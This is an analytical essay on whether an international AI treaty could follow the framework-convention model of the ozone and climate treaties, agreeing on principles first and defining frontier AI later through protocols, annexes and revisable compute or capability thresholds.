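# Framework conventions on AI: agreeing on principles first and defining frontier AI later

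## What a framework convention is, and what it could leave undefined about AI

A framework convention is a treaty that sets the aims of an international regime, gives its member states some broad duties and creates the bodies that will run it. Later agreements, called protocols, add the detail. States have used the method mainly for environmental problems, and the best-known examples are the ozone convention of 1985 and the climate convention of 1992. Some scholars now propose the same design for artificial intelligence, where it would let states agree on principles before they define the technology. Governments worry most about what policy papers call frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Nobody has yet produced a technical definition of it that others accept and that stays accurate for long, and no treaty in force defines the term.

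### Aims first, details later

Framework conventions have no legal definition and follow no fixed model, as the international lawyer Matz-Lück pointed out in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* (2009). But these treaties all set out objectives, broad commitments and a general system of governance, and leave detailed rules and specific targets to other agreements, which states may negotiate at the same time or years later.

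In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas start from that article to ask what a framework convention could do for AI, and they describe the usual clauses more concretely. A statement of objectives covers both the convention and the whole set of agreements that should grow out of it. Other clauses give the parties (the states that have joined) general duties, such as taking "measures" or developing policies. The convention also sets up institutions, normally a conference of the parties, which is the regular meeting of the member states, and a secretariat for the administrative work. The general duties are vague, but they legally bind every party from the day the convention enters into force.

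The alternative is a stand-alone treaty. Some stand-alone treaties are comprehensive, with rules meant to govern a whole subject by themselves. Others, which Matz-Lück called piecemeal, regulate one aspect of a larger problem as states find it at the time and provide no means of reaching further agreements. In *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*, Gehring (2007) used a term from economics to call a stand-alone treaty a "complete contract", because negotiators have to write it so fully that nothing is left to decide. An "incomplete contract" deliberately leaves some matters open. As examples of what can go wrong with complete contracts, Gehring gave two conservation treaties, one for the Americas from 1940 and one for Africa from 1968. Neither had its own institutions to amend or administer it, and they became known as sleeping treaties. He argued that environmental problems are unstable things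 to regulate because they depend on economic growth, technology and changing preferences, and that governments often write the early rules under scientific uncertainty. He was writing about pollution and wildlife, but the description fits AI at least as well.

Negotiators can also mix the two. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste contains detailed duties about moving waste across borders, because states agreed on those. It left liability for damage to be settled in a protocol, which states adopted ten years later. Villalobos and Maas call this a hybrid approach.

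Matz-Lück cautioned that the two-step method is not in itself easier to negotiate or more flexible than any other, because protocols are also treaties and follow the ordinary law and practice of treaties. Splitting an agreement in two postpones the hard bargaining but may not make it any easier.

### How a state becomes bound

A treaty usually binds only the states that have ratified it, and signing it is not enough. Negotiators adopt a text, governments sign it, and each government then ratifies it under its own constitution, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty enters into force once the number of states specified in its text have ratified it.

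Negotiators, at least in environmental talks, mostly adopt texts by consensus. As Gehring explains it, a decision passes under this rule if no representative raises an objection and presents it as an obstacle to the decision. Negotiators put disputed words in square brackets and remove the brackets as objections are dropped. A state that does not care counts as agreeing, but any state can veto what the group adopts. Each state then chooses separately whether to ratify the result.

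A protocol goes through all of this again, because it is a new treaty with its own ratifications and its own date of entry into force. A state that has joined the convention has no obligations under the protocol until it ratifies that too. Most protocols are open only to parties to the parent convention. A few regimes have tried to prevent states from joining the convention alone. According to Gehring, states could not ratify the 1976 Barcelona Convention on the Mediterranean without accepting substantive obligations in protocols at the same time.

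An annex works differently, because it belongs to a treaty that the state has already joined. It usually holds technical material, such as a list of species or substances, and many treaties let the parties amend it by a simpler procedure than the treaty itself, without new ratification. An early example is the whaling convention of 1946, whose detailed rules are in a schedule that the parties can amend by a qualified majority. Treaties of this kind commonly let an outvoted government opt out of a change by objecting within a set period, but the change binds any government that doesn't object.

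This helps explain why a government may join a convention and then refuse its protocols. Joining requires little, since the duties are general and the government probably thinks it meets them already. It also brings a seat at later talks. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Timothy Meyer, who argued that standing bodies of this sort assure states of a right to take part in future negotiations. The protocols contain the more demanding commitments, and a government can argue for a weaker protocol and then decline to join it.

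Gehring thought that the arrangement still puts pressure on reluctant members, because they face continuing demands from other states and domestic groups, as well as each new round of shared scientific findings. He also noted that Lawrence Susskind, in a 1994 book on environmental diplomacy, had called the convention-protocol approach "fundamentally flawed", and that George Downs and two co-authors had asked in the title of a 2000 article whether the idea was a triumph of hope or of experience.

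### What a treaty can postpone

"Left the definition for later" may mean several things when said of a treaty, and the differences matter a good deal for AI.

- The **scope definition** is the general wording that says what the treaty is about, for example "artificial intelligence systems" or "advanced general-purpose AI".
- The **technical definition** is the list, measure or threshold that says exactly which items a duty applies to, for example every model above a certain size.
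- The **duties** are what states must do about those items: test them, license them, report on them, ban them.

A treaty can leave its technical definitions open, postpone some of its duties, or do both. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, sets out the core duties in its main text and lists the protected species in annexes, so the parties can keep revising the technical definition without changing the duties. In the 1979 convention on long-range air pollution, states agreed on the subject and on duties to cooperate, report and share information, but could not agree on meaningful cuts to any major pollutant. Later protocols dealt with the pollutants, beginning with sulphur dioxide, and each added both a technical definition and a duty. In the Basel case, states postponed only one particular duty.

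Scope is the hardest of these to put off. Negotiators need some idea of the subject before they know whom to invite, and as Gehring noted, the choice of issues and participants shapes which bargains are possible. They can still define the scope so loosely that they have to argue about it again later.

The effect of leaving frontier AI undefined depends on the duties in the treaty. If a treaty required its parties to inspect frontier AI without defining it, each government would decide for itself what to inspect. Some framework conventions are meant to work roughly this way. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Ritual of Treaties as Gestures* (2022) quotes a definition under which the detail may be left to national legislation instead of protocols. If a treaty set a precise threshold but attached no duty to it, everyone would know which models counted, but governments would not have to do anything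 about them.

Both patterns already exist in domestic rules on AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals as they stood on 30 July 2026. It includes the European Union but not the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models. Of the 101 texts, 42 defined general-purpose AI or an equivalent term. Of the 20 that were binding law, 15 imposed obligations without defining the class of models. Nearly half of the non-binding texts did define it, so governments seem to find the definition easier when the text is not binding.

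Some of that is harmless, because the binding duties mostly fall on platforms, purchasers and other firms that older laws already regulated, so the drafters did not have to specify exactly what kind of model was involved. A treaty aimed at the developers of frontier models would have to specify this.

### Why frontier AI is hard to define

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, calls "frontier" a moving label that applies to any model that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use. A model can therefore lose the label when a competitor releases something better, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Schwab and colleagues treat frontier AI as the subset of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art.

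To define frontier AI in law, drafters need a property that somebody can check. The most convenient is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training starts. But compute is only an indirect measure of the capabilities that governments fear. As methods improve, developers can achieve the same capabilities with less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant for, while still covering large but mediocre ones.

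A definition based on measured capability is closer to what people worry about. A regulator would test whether a model can, for example, find and exploit software flaws, and would cover the model if it can. But the regulator can test a model only after it has been built. Somebody also has to choose the tests, and a small, efficient model may pass tests that a much bigger one fails.

A rule based on intended use works well for products with one job, such as software that screens job applicants. But a general-purpose model's capabilities come from training and pass to every system that other companies build on it, so, as Schwab and colleagues observe, no single application reveals them. A rule based on use could treat the same model as harmless in a homework helper and dangerous in a tool for attacking power grids.

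California's 2025 frontier AI law defines frontier models by training compute. Under the statute, as reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a frontier model is a foundation model (a general model on which others can build) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The department must review the definition every year and recommend changes, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Schwab and colleagues used California's threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. On published estimates, the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere both fell below it, so neither country counted. A lower threshold might have changed the list of countries.

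The European Union's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its strictest class if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators judge with technical tools such as benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has those capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The European Commission must amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu) mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. In October, Rijo still gave the figure as 10²⁵.

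The property worth measuring sometimes changes too. In November 2026, about a year after California's law passed, the state's government published recommendations that include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The number of operations used to train a model does not show whether anyone is using it to design its successor.

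### Before signature or afterwards

An AI agreement could settle the technical definition before states sign it or afterwards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma" in its discussion of California's AI law. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is harder for treaty negotiators, because a legislature can usually amend its own statute by majority vote, while amending a treaty often requires consensus and another round of ratifications.

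If a treaty defines frontier AI from the start, every government knows what it is accepting, and the treaty's duties apply to a defined set of systems from the day it enters into force. No government gets a second chance to block the definition. But the talks may never finish, or they may settle on a threshold that is out of date before enough parliaments have ratified the treaty.

If states define frontier AI after adopting the convention, they can create the institutions and gather members while agreement on principles is possible, then write the technical protocol later with better evidence. But by then the reluctant states will be members. Under a consensus rule, any of them can block the protocol, and under any rule they can decline to ratify it. This problem is more serious for frontier AI than for most subjects because so few countries host the leading developers. A protocol that the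 United States or China refused to join would not cover many of the models it was written for.

One compromise is to agree on a first definition before signature and put it in an annex that the parties can change by vote. Much then depends on the voting rule, whether a state that loses the vote can opt out, and whether anyone is willing to use the procedure. The European Commission, for example, can change its compute figure without ratification by any country. Experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but Bertuzzi reported that as of April 2026 it had not committed to an update.

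## The ozone treaties: a list of chemicals agreed within three years

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. By the early 1980s many scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents, were carrying chlorine up to this layer and destroying ozone. In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework convention that limits no chemicals, and in September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which lists eight chemicals and caps them. The climate protocols came more slowly, so ozone is the most encouraging precedent for agreeing on principles for AI now and defining frontier AI soon afterwards.

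### What Vienna settled

The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985) requires its parties to take "appropriate measures" against human activities that modify the ozone layer. They must cooperate in research and, "should it be found" that these activities do harm, pass laws to control them. The convention creates a conference of the parties, which can adopt protocols, but sets no numerical limits.

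Annex I of the Vienna Convention lists substances that scientists thought might modify the ozone layer, including CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113, CFC-114 and the bromine compound halon-1301. But the list also includes carbon dioxide, methane and water, so nobody could have used it as it stood to decide what to restrict. The parties only have to study these substances and exchange information about them, such as production and trade figures. The negotiators therefore had a clear subject and a long list of possible causes, and mostly postponed deciding what countries would have to do about them. Frontier AI is at an earlier stage, since governments have not yet agreed on what to count.

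Negotiators had tried to settle the duties as well. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had run a working group since 1982, and UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) describes the deadlock. Canada, speaking for six countries known as the Toronto group, proposed that each government choose one of four sets of measures, most of which cut the use of CFCs in aerosol sprays. The European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, wanted a ceiling on factories' capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, plus a smaller cut in CFC use in aerosols. Each side proposed something close to what it already did at home.

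Each side also had a good objection to the other's plan. The American expert pointed out that the EEC's ceiling was so far above current production that the damage might be done before the ceiling had any effect. The Commission of the European Communities partly conceded this in its *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985), which said that European plants were running at about 65 per cent of capacity and might not reach the limit until 2000. But the Commission also had figures showing that cutting aerosols was not enough. Between 1976 and 1983, the main producers' sales of the two chemicals for aerosols fell from 432,000 to 212,000 tonnes a year, while sales for all other uses rose from 318,000 to 433,000.

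The working group sent both texts to Vienna, where governments could not agree on either. Instead, in a resolution reproduced on the Dutch government's legal site Overheid.nl, the conference asked UNEP to convene a new working group on CFCs and authorised another conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". It also called for a workshop to reach a common understanding of likely CFC production and the cost of controls.

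Governments met that date without the convention's own institutions. As Gehring explained in *International Environmental Regimes*, talks on the protocol began long before the convention entered into force, so they took place within UNEP and not in the conference of the parties. The UN registered the convention only on 22 September 1988, a year after Montreal. The ozone case is therefore poor evidence that a standing treaty body would produce a technical protocol on AI. It better supports attaching a narrow mandate and a date to an AI convention, and starting work on the protocol before anyone has ratified the convention.

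### Eight chemicals and their weights

The 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988) defines a controlled substance as one listed in Annex A, whether alone or in a mixture. The definition excludes chemicals already inside a manufactured product, such as a refrigerator.

Each chemical has a weight, its ozone-depleting potential, which estimates how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The estimate combines how much of the chemical survives to reach the stratosphere, how long it lasts there and how efficiently it destroys ozone. The current weights, from UNEP's *Annex A*, are these:

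| Chemical | Group | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | I | 1.0 |
| CFC-12 | I | 1.0 |
| CFC-113 | I | 0.8 |
| CFC-114 | I | 1.0 |
| CFC-115 | I | 0.6 |
| Halon-1211 | II | 3.0 |
| Halon-1301 | II | 10.0 |
| Halon-2402 | II | 6.0 |

Suppose that in 1986 a country made 100 tonnes of CFC-11, 50 tonnes of CFC-113 and 10 tonnes of halon-1301, and neither imported nor exported any. Its totals are:

- Group I: (100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.8) = 140 weighted tonnes
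- Group II: 10 × 10.0 = 100 weighted tonnes

The 1987 limits applied separately to the country's Group I and Group II chemicals. Its consumption of Group I chemicals (production plus imports minus exports) had to stay at or below 140 weighted tonnes from the seventh month after the protocol entered into force, then fall to 112 from July 1993 and to 70 from July 1998. Group II consumption was only frozen at 100, starting three years after entry into force. Similar limits applied to production, with some extra room to supply developing countries.

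Within a group, the country can choose where to cut. To get from 140 to 70, it could stop making CFC-113, which removes 40, and make 30 fewer tonnes of CFC-11. It cannot give up halons instead. The United States had proposed weighting all the chemicals together, which would have let the country make most of a 50 per cent cut just by giving up its 10 tonnes of halon.

The list was still in dispute a few months before Montreal. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), on a session that April, recorded general agreement on CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113. Some delegations wanted more information about CFC-114 and CFC-115, and one argued that UNEP's governing council had given the group no mandate to discuss halons. Industry made very little CFC-114 or CFC-115 at the time, but the scientific subgroup wanted them on the list because companies could otherwise replace CFC-11 and CFC-12 with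 chemicals that did comparable damage. Anyone who defines frontier AI has the same problem, because developers could switch to models just outside the definition that carry comparable risks.

The scientists also warned that several of their weights were provisional. Their table included seven of the eight chemicals, and the current annex gives all seven the same weights. But the factsheet *ODP values* (2016) lists later estimates of 12 to 16 for halon-1301, compared with the treaty's 10.

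This error matters only when a country trades one halon off against another. If the true weight of halon-1301 is 16, the country in the example had a 1986 level of 160 weighted tonnes, not 100. But its limit would also have been 160, so it could still make exactly 10 tonnes. By contrast, if a compute threshold for AI is wrong, the rule covers the wrong models.

### Changing the list and the limits

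The parties can revise all this in two ways. The difference matters for AI because a definition of frontier AI would need revising more often than a list of chemicals.

An **adjustment** changes the weights of chemicals already on the list, or the limits on them. Under the 1987 rules, the parties must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can decide, if they account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies them. The Vienna Convention's ordinary procedure for annexes is weaker, since it gives each government six months to reject a change. The parties later revised the voting rule, and according to Gehring the two-thirds must now include a majority of developing countries and a majority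 of developed ones.

The parties used this power in London on 29 June 1990 to adjust the limits on the original eight chemicals. The changes entered into force on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990), unusually fast for treaty law.

Putting a new chemical under control requires an **amendment**. It also passes by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, but it binds only the parties that ratify it. By default, two-thirds of the protocol's parties must ratify an amendment before it takes effect. The 1990 amendment would have needed 38 ratifications, but the parties lowered the number to 20 to save time. The amendments left members with different obligations. Gehring reported that by November 2004, 175 of the protocol's 188 parties had accepted the 1990 amendment, but only 84 had accepted the 1999 one.

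The Kigali Amendment of 2016 used this slower route to bring in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which an adjustment could not have covered because they were on none of the protocol's lists. HFCs, which industry had adopted as replacements for CFCs, contain no chlorine or bromine and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The scientists' table of April 1987 already included one of them, then called CFC-134a, as a promising substitute with a weight of zero. The amended text of the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) now lists HFCs in their own annex, Annex F.

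The protocol's designers also made the final cut in CFCs the default. The April 1987 draft contained one version in which the cut would happen only if a majority of the parties later voted for it, and another in which it would happen unless two-thirds voted against it. The designers chose the second version and made the cut harder to cancel by requiring that the two-thirds also account for two-thirds of consumption. An AI protocol could treat its thresholds the same way, with a scheduled revision that takes effect unless the parties stop it.

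The adjustment procedure would be much harder to copy. Gehring found that, as of 2007, the parties had made every adjustment by consensus and no other treaty had adopted the procedure. He thought governments accepted the procedure because they knew the chemicals involved and expected to phase them out anyway. A government that gave up its veto over the definition of frontier AI would know far less about what it might later be outvoted on.

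### Why it went so quickly

CFCs were as easy to measure in January 1985, when the talks were deadlocked, as in September 1987, when the Montreal Protocol was signed, and much the same companies made them. Both facts are among the usual explanations for the agreement, and they did make it workable, but they cannot explain its timing by themselves, so something else must have changed.

A tonne of CFC-11 is the same substance whoever makes it, and governments could report their production, imports and exports for 1986 and every later year. But they depended on industry for the numbers. Gehring noted that only the producers could supply the output figures used in the atmospheric models. Training compute is partly comparable, since developers can count operations, but outsiders such as Schwab and colleagues have had to rely on published estimates. A compute threshold also becomes outdated as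 methods improve, whereas better manufacturing does not make a tonne of CFC-11 more destructive.

Frontier AI has a closer parallel with the ozone case in its small number of producers. The Commission of the European Communities wanted to control production because there were few producers and many thousands of users. It counted 20 companies in Western Europe, Japan, Australia and the Americas excluding Argentina, and assumed they accounted for about 90 per cent of world capacity. Frontier AI is probably at least as concentrated, since not even France and Canada counted as hosts of a frontier developer in Schwab and colleagues' survey.

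But it also matters which countries the producers are in. The United States, a major CFC producer, was one of the governments pushing for limits. Neither China nor India appears among the 33 countries at the April 1987 session, and the protocol could start without them because most of the major polluters signed at once. A protocol on frontier AI would have to include China from the start. Every additional tonne of CFC had to be made in a factory, but once a developer has published a model, others can copy it and run it without the developer's help, so control over producers does not last as long.

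Substitutes made the cuts affordable, but many were not yet available in 1987. Canada's expert had said in 1985 that alternatives to CFCs were cheaper for aerosols but costly for refrigeration and foam. Two years later, the scientists' table included several promising compounds that nobody yet made in commercial quantities. The European Commission argued that limiting supply would push users towards substitutes, so the treaty was partly a way to create a market for them.

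Frontier AI has no good counterpart to the substitutes for CFCs. Customers wanted CFCs for cooling or spraying, and a different molecule could do that without the chlorine. With a frontier model, the capability that governments fear is often the one that customers pay for. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and attackers. Smaller or more specialised models could replace frontier models in some jobs, which would make a limit less disruptive, but they would lack the same general ability.

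The evidence changed between Vienna and Montreal. In January 1985 UNEP's director told the working group that historical data had not yet shown a significant human-caused loss of ozone. Gehring pointed out that the case for action had until then rested on theory and models. In May, two months after Vienna, British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica.

The ozone hole must have made inaction harder to defend, but it does not seem to be the whole explanation. The UNEP report of the April 1987 session does not mention Antarctica. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, emphasised at the session that the modellers now agreed. European and American delegates had left an earlier meeting with different predictions, so UNEP brought the main modelling groups together in Würzburg, West Germany, and had them run the same nine scenarios. Their results were very similar. Tolba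 concluded that nobody could use scientific disagreement as a reason to oppose controls any longer. West Germany's delegate accepted that the link between CFC emissions and harm to health had not been strictly proved scientifically, but called for severe restrictions anyway. This fits Gehring's view that negotiators need a shared reading of the science more than they need certainty.

A serious AI accident or attack could alarm the public as much as the ozone hole did, but negotiators still wouldn't know which property of a model to limit. The ozone finding was easier to act on because scientists had suspected CFCs for more than a decade. AI researchers could copy the Würzburg comparison of ozone models by having rival groups run the same tests on the same AI models and report where their results agree. This would help with the "evidence dilemma" that Ziosi and colleagues described, but it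 would be harder than comparing ozone models, which all predicted the same physical quantity.

The protocol's trade limits probably explain its wide membership better than they explain how quickly it was drafted. Each party had to ban imports of controlled substances from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. From 1993, exports to non-parties also counted against the exporter's own consumption limit. A party that made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and sold 20 to a non-party could report consumption of 80 tonnes in 1992, but had to report 100 in 1993. A non-party could avoid the import ban by proving that it complied with the protocol. The American delegation said openly that it wanted to make staying out unprofitable. A legal expert from GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, thought the measures were permissible, but warned that a challenge would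 become more likely as the number of restricted goods grew.

The effect of these limits alone is hard to judge, because the parties also offered money. In 1990 they created a fund for developing countries, initially worth $160 to $240 million over three years, and Gehring credits it with bringing in important countries that had stayed out. Developing countries with low consumption could also delay the cuts by ten years.

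AI treaties could restrict access to advanced chips, cloud computing or customers, and some scholars have proposed economic incentives of this kind. Customs officers can stop shipments of chips, but AI services are harder to police. The ozone negotiators had a similar problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing any, such as electronic parts cleaned with a CFC solvent. They gave the parties five years to determine whether banning such imports was feasible. The strength of the threat also depends on which countries join the treaty. The ozone treaty's early members included most of the major polluters, so outsiders risked losing important suppliers and markets. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI protocol, members that carried out the threat would cut themselves off from some of the best models in the world.

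## The climate treaties: the gases were defined, the commitments fell short

Governments used the ozone design again for climate change, and it worked much more slowly. They adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) in May 1992, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994. Two later treaties added most of the detail. Developed countries accepted binding emissions limits in the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, and every country agreed to set its own target in the Paris Agreement of December 2015.

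Negotiators took five and a half years after the climate convention to agree on the Kyoto text, compared with two and a half years between the ozone convention and the Montreal Protocol. Kyoto then took another seven years to ratify and entered into force in February 2005, about thirteen years after states adopted the climate convention. Paris took less than a year to ratify and entered into force in November 2016, about twenty-four years after the convention's adoption.

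The wait was much longer for some of the open questions than for others:

| What the 1992 convention left open | How the parties settled it |
|---|---|
| Which gases count towards a limit | Kyoto listed six in 1997, and a 2012 amendment added a seventh |
| How far developed countries must limit emissions | Kyoto set binding limits for 2008 to 2012 |
| How much warming is dangerous | A 2010 decision set a goal of 2°C, and Paris added 1.5°C in 2015 |
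| Whether developing countries need targets | Since Paris, every country sets its own |
| How the conference votes on most matters | They never have |

### From a physical effect to a list

The convention, published by the United Nations (1992), defines greenhouse gases as gases in the atmosphere, natural or man-made, that "absorb and re-emit infrared radiation". This includes far more than anyone meant to regulate, such as water vapour and CFCs, which are exempt from the convention's duties because the Montreal Protocol controls them. But the definition has lasted, and the Kyoto negotiators adopted it unchanged. It would also cover a gas first manufactured after 1992.

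This broad definition was enough for the duties set in 1992. Each country had to publish an inventory of its emissions and a programme for dealing with them, using methods that the parties would agree on later. Developed countries also had to adopt policies to limit emissions, with the "aim" of returning them to 1990 levels. A neighbouring clause mentions the end of the decade, but only to say that a return to "earlier levels" by then would help, so the wording contained no promise on emission levels that a government could break.

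Binding limits needed a list of the gases they covered. Annex A of the Kyoto Protocol (United Nations, 1998) lists carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, sulphur hexafluoride and two families of fluorinated chemicals, HFCs and PFCs. Negotiators combined the gases using weights called global warming potentials, which convert a tonne of each gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

Suppose a tonne of methane counts as 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that in 1990 a country emitted 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 5 million tonnes of methane. Its total is 300 + (5 × 20) = 400 million weighted tonnes. If its target is 92 per cent of the 1990 level, it may emit 368 million a year on average, or 1,840 million over the five years from 2008 to 2012. Halving its methane would cut its total by 50 million a year, more than the 32 million required, so it could meet the target without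 reducing carbon dioxide.

The Montreal Protocol kept CFCs and halons in separate groups, but Kyoto allowed trade-offs among all six entries on its list, so an error in the weights did more harm under Kyoto. If methane's true weight were 10, the same country would need to save 28 million tonnes a year, and halving its methane would save only 25 million. The parties can revise the weights, but under the United Nations text of the protocol, a new weight applies only to commitments that states adopt after the revision, so existing targets do not change. An AI protocol could likewise apply a new threshold only to models that developers start training after a set date.

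Adding a gas was much harder. Kyoto has a six-month opt-out procedure like the Vienna Convention's, but the negotiators limited it to annexes added later. Three-quarters of the parties have to ratify any change to the two original annexes, which list the gases and the targets. At Doha in 2012 the parties agreed to add a seventh gas, nitrogen trifluoride, along with new targets for 2013 to 2020. The amendment needed 144 acceptances, according to the UNFCCC secretariat, and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

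Defining the gases was easier than the rest of the technical work. A limit on a country's net emissions also requires rules on how to count forests and soils, how countries may trade allowances and who checks the figures. The Kyoto text left much of this for later. Bothe writes in *The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* that many governments were reluctant to ratify until they knew these details. The parties failed to agree on them at The Hague in 2000 and finished only at Marrakech in late 2001. Governments could similarly delay ratifying an AI protocol that set a compute threshold without rules for counting compute, for example when one company fine-tunes a model that another has trained.

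The AI equivalent of the 1992 wording would be a definition based on capability, which would probably outlast any compute threshold. But a model's capabilities are harder to establish than whether a gas absorbs infrared, which a laboratory can settle permanently. A model's abilities depend partly on the tools and instructions people give it, and testers may keep finding new abilities.

### How much warming is dangerous

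The convention's objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate system. It does not specify that level, and says only that ecosystems should have time to adapt, food production should not be threatened and economic development should be able to continue.

Measurement could not fill this gap the way it had filled the gap about gases. Scientists can estimate how far the sea will rise at a given temperature, but whether that rise is acceptable depends on whose losses count, and low-lying islands and oil exporters were never likely to agree on that. A treaty on AI models that pose "unacceptable risks" would have the same problem. Testers could report how often a model breaks into a simulated network, but governments would still have to decide what rate is unacceptable.

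The 2°C limit came out of a political bargain. A group of leaders recognised it in the Copenhagen Accord, which they drafted at the 2009 conference. Six countries openly opposed the accord, and the conference did not formally adopt it (Depledge, 2024, *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*). A year later in Cancún the parties adopted the 2°C goal in a package of decisions, over Bolivia's objection. The Paris Agreement then put the goal into a treaty, worded as keeping warming "well below" 2°C and "pursuing efforts" to hold it to 1.5°C.

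These are temperatures, whereas the 1992 objective was about the concentration of gases in the air. Neither figure sets a limit on any country's emissions. *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) explains that scientists can convert a temperature goal into a carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can still release. No binding agreement divides that budget among countries, and under Paris each government chooses its own contribution.

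The lack of an agreed definition of dangerous warming does not seem to have caused the delay. At Kyoto, developed countries accepted binding emissions limits thirteen years before the parties adopted a common figure for it. After they did, the next treaty imposed weaker duties.

### A voting rule that nobody adopted

The convention required the first conference of the parties, held in Berlin in 1995, to adopt its own rules of procedure by consensus. The secretariat prepared a draft based on earlier treaties. Draft rule 42 allowed a two-thirds majority to decide if all efforts at consensus failed.

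Depledge describes how negotiations over this ordinary clause stalled. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, argued that the conference should take decisions of substance only by consensus. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led the effort, advised by American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies. The lobbyists passed notes to delegates during meetings so openly that the chair banned anyone without a government badge from the floor. Small island states and Germany had already proposed protocols with binding targets, and a consensus rule would let the oil exporters block them.

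Rich countries also contributed to the deadlock. The United States and France, among others, wanted decisions about money to require consensus, since developing countries could outvote the donors. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, reported that two weeks of consultations under the conference's president, Angela Merkel, produced no agreement. The parties failed again in 1996. They have applied the draft rules ever since without adopting them, except for rule 42, which they don't apply. In March 2024, Depledge found no serious effort to settle that rule.

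Any government could keep its veto, because abolishing the veto also required consensus. An AI convention could avoid this problem by stating the voting rule in the treaty. The climate convention does so for its own amendments, which can pass with three-quarters of the votes, but it states no majority for adopting protocols, so those need consensus. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to use the amendment procedure to write a voting rule into the convention. Too few governments supported them, and the amendment would have bound only those that ratified it.

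In practice, the parties have applied consensus inconsistently. In 1995 they adopted the Berlin Mandate, which launched the Kyoto talks, while a few countries, mainly from OPEC, waved their nameplates in objection. In Cancún the president told Bolivia that one delegation had no right of veto. In Doha the president declared the Kyoto amendment adopted while Russia was asking to speak. But in Copenhagen six objections were enough to block consensus. The outcome seems to depend largely on who objects and how willing the chair is to overrule them.

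Depledge concludes that the lack of a voting rule did not prevent Kyoto or Paris, but that the parties dropped, weakened or postponed countless smaller decisions because of a handful of objections. A majority vote also could not have forced a country to ratify. The United States, then the largest emitter, did not block the Kyoto text but later declined to ratify it.

### A list of countries that hardly changed

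Annex I of the convention lists 35 countries and the European Economic Community. They had the softly worded duty to limit emissions, and the richer ones, listed in Annex II, also had to help pay for developing countries' efforts. All other parties had only general duties. The Kyoto Protocol kept this division. Its Annex B sets targets for 38 countries and the European Community as a percentage of their emissions in 1990 or another base year. The target was 92 percent for the Community, 93 for the United States, 94 for Japan, 100 for Russia and 108 for Australia, which could therefore increase its emissions.

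In 1992 the division was easy to defend because developed countries had released most of the greenhouse gases up to then. Bothe calls the principle of "North first" the essential compromise between rich and poor. Without it, many developing countries might not have joined. But negotiators had listed countries by name instead of setting a test, so a country did not join the list when it grew richer or began to emit much more. According to Stoddard and colleagues, developing countries produced about half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2018, though their emissions per person averaged less than a quarter of those in developed countries.

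The convention required the parties to review the lists by the end of 1998, but they could amend them only "with the approval of the Party concerned". Similarly, nobody could change a country's Kyoto target without its written consent. Countries not on the lists could volunteer for the developed countries' duties. The annex grew from 36 entries to 43. The additions included six European countries that are on Kyoto's list but not in the 1992 annex, and four of them had been part of Czechoslovakia or Yugoslavia.

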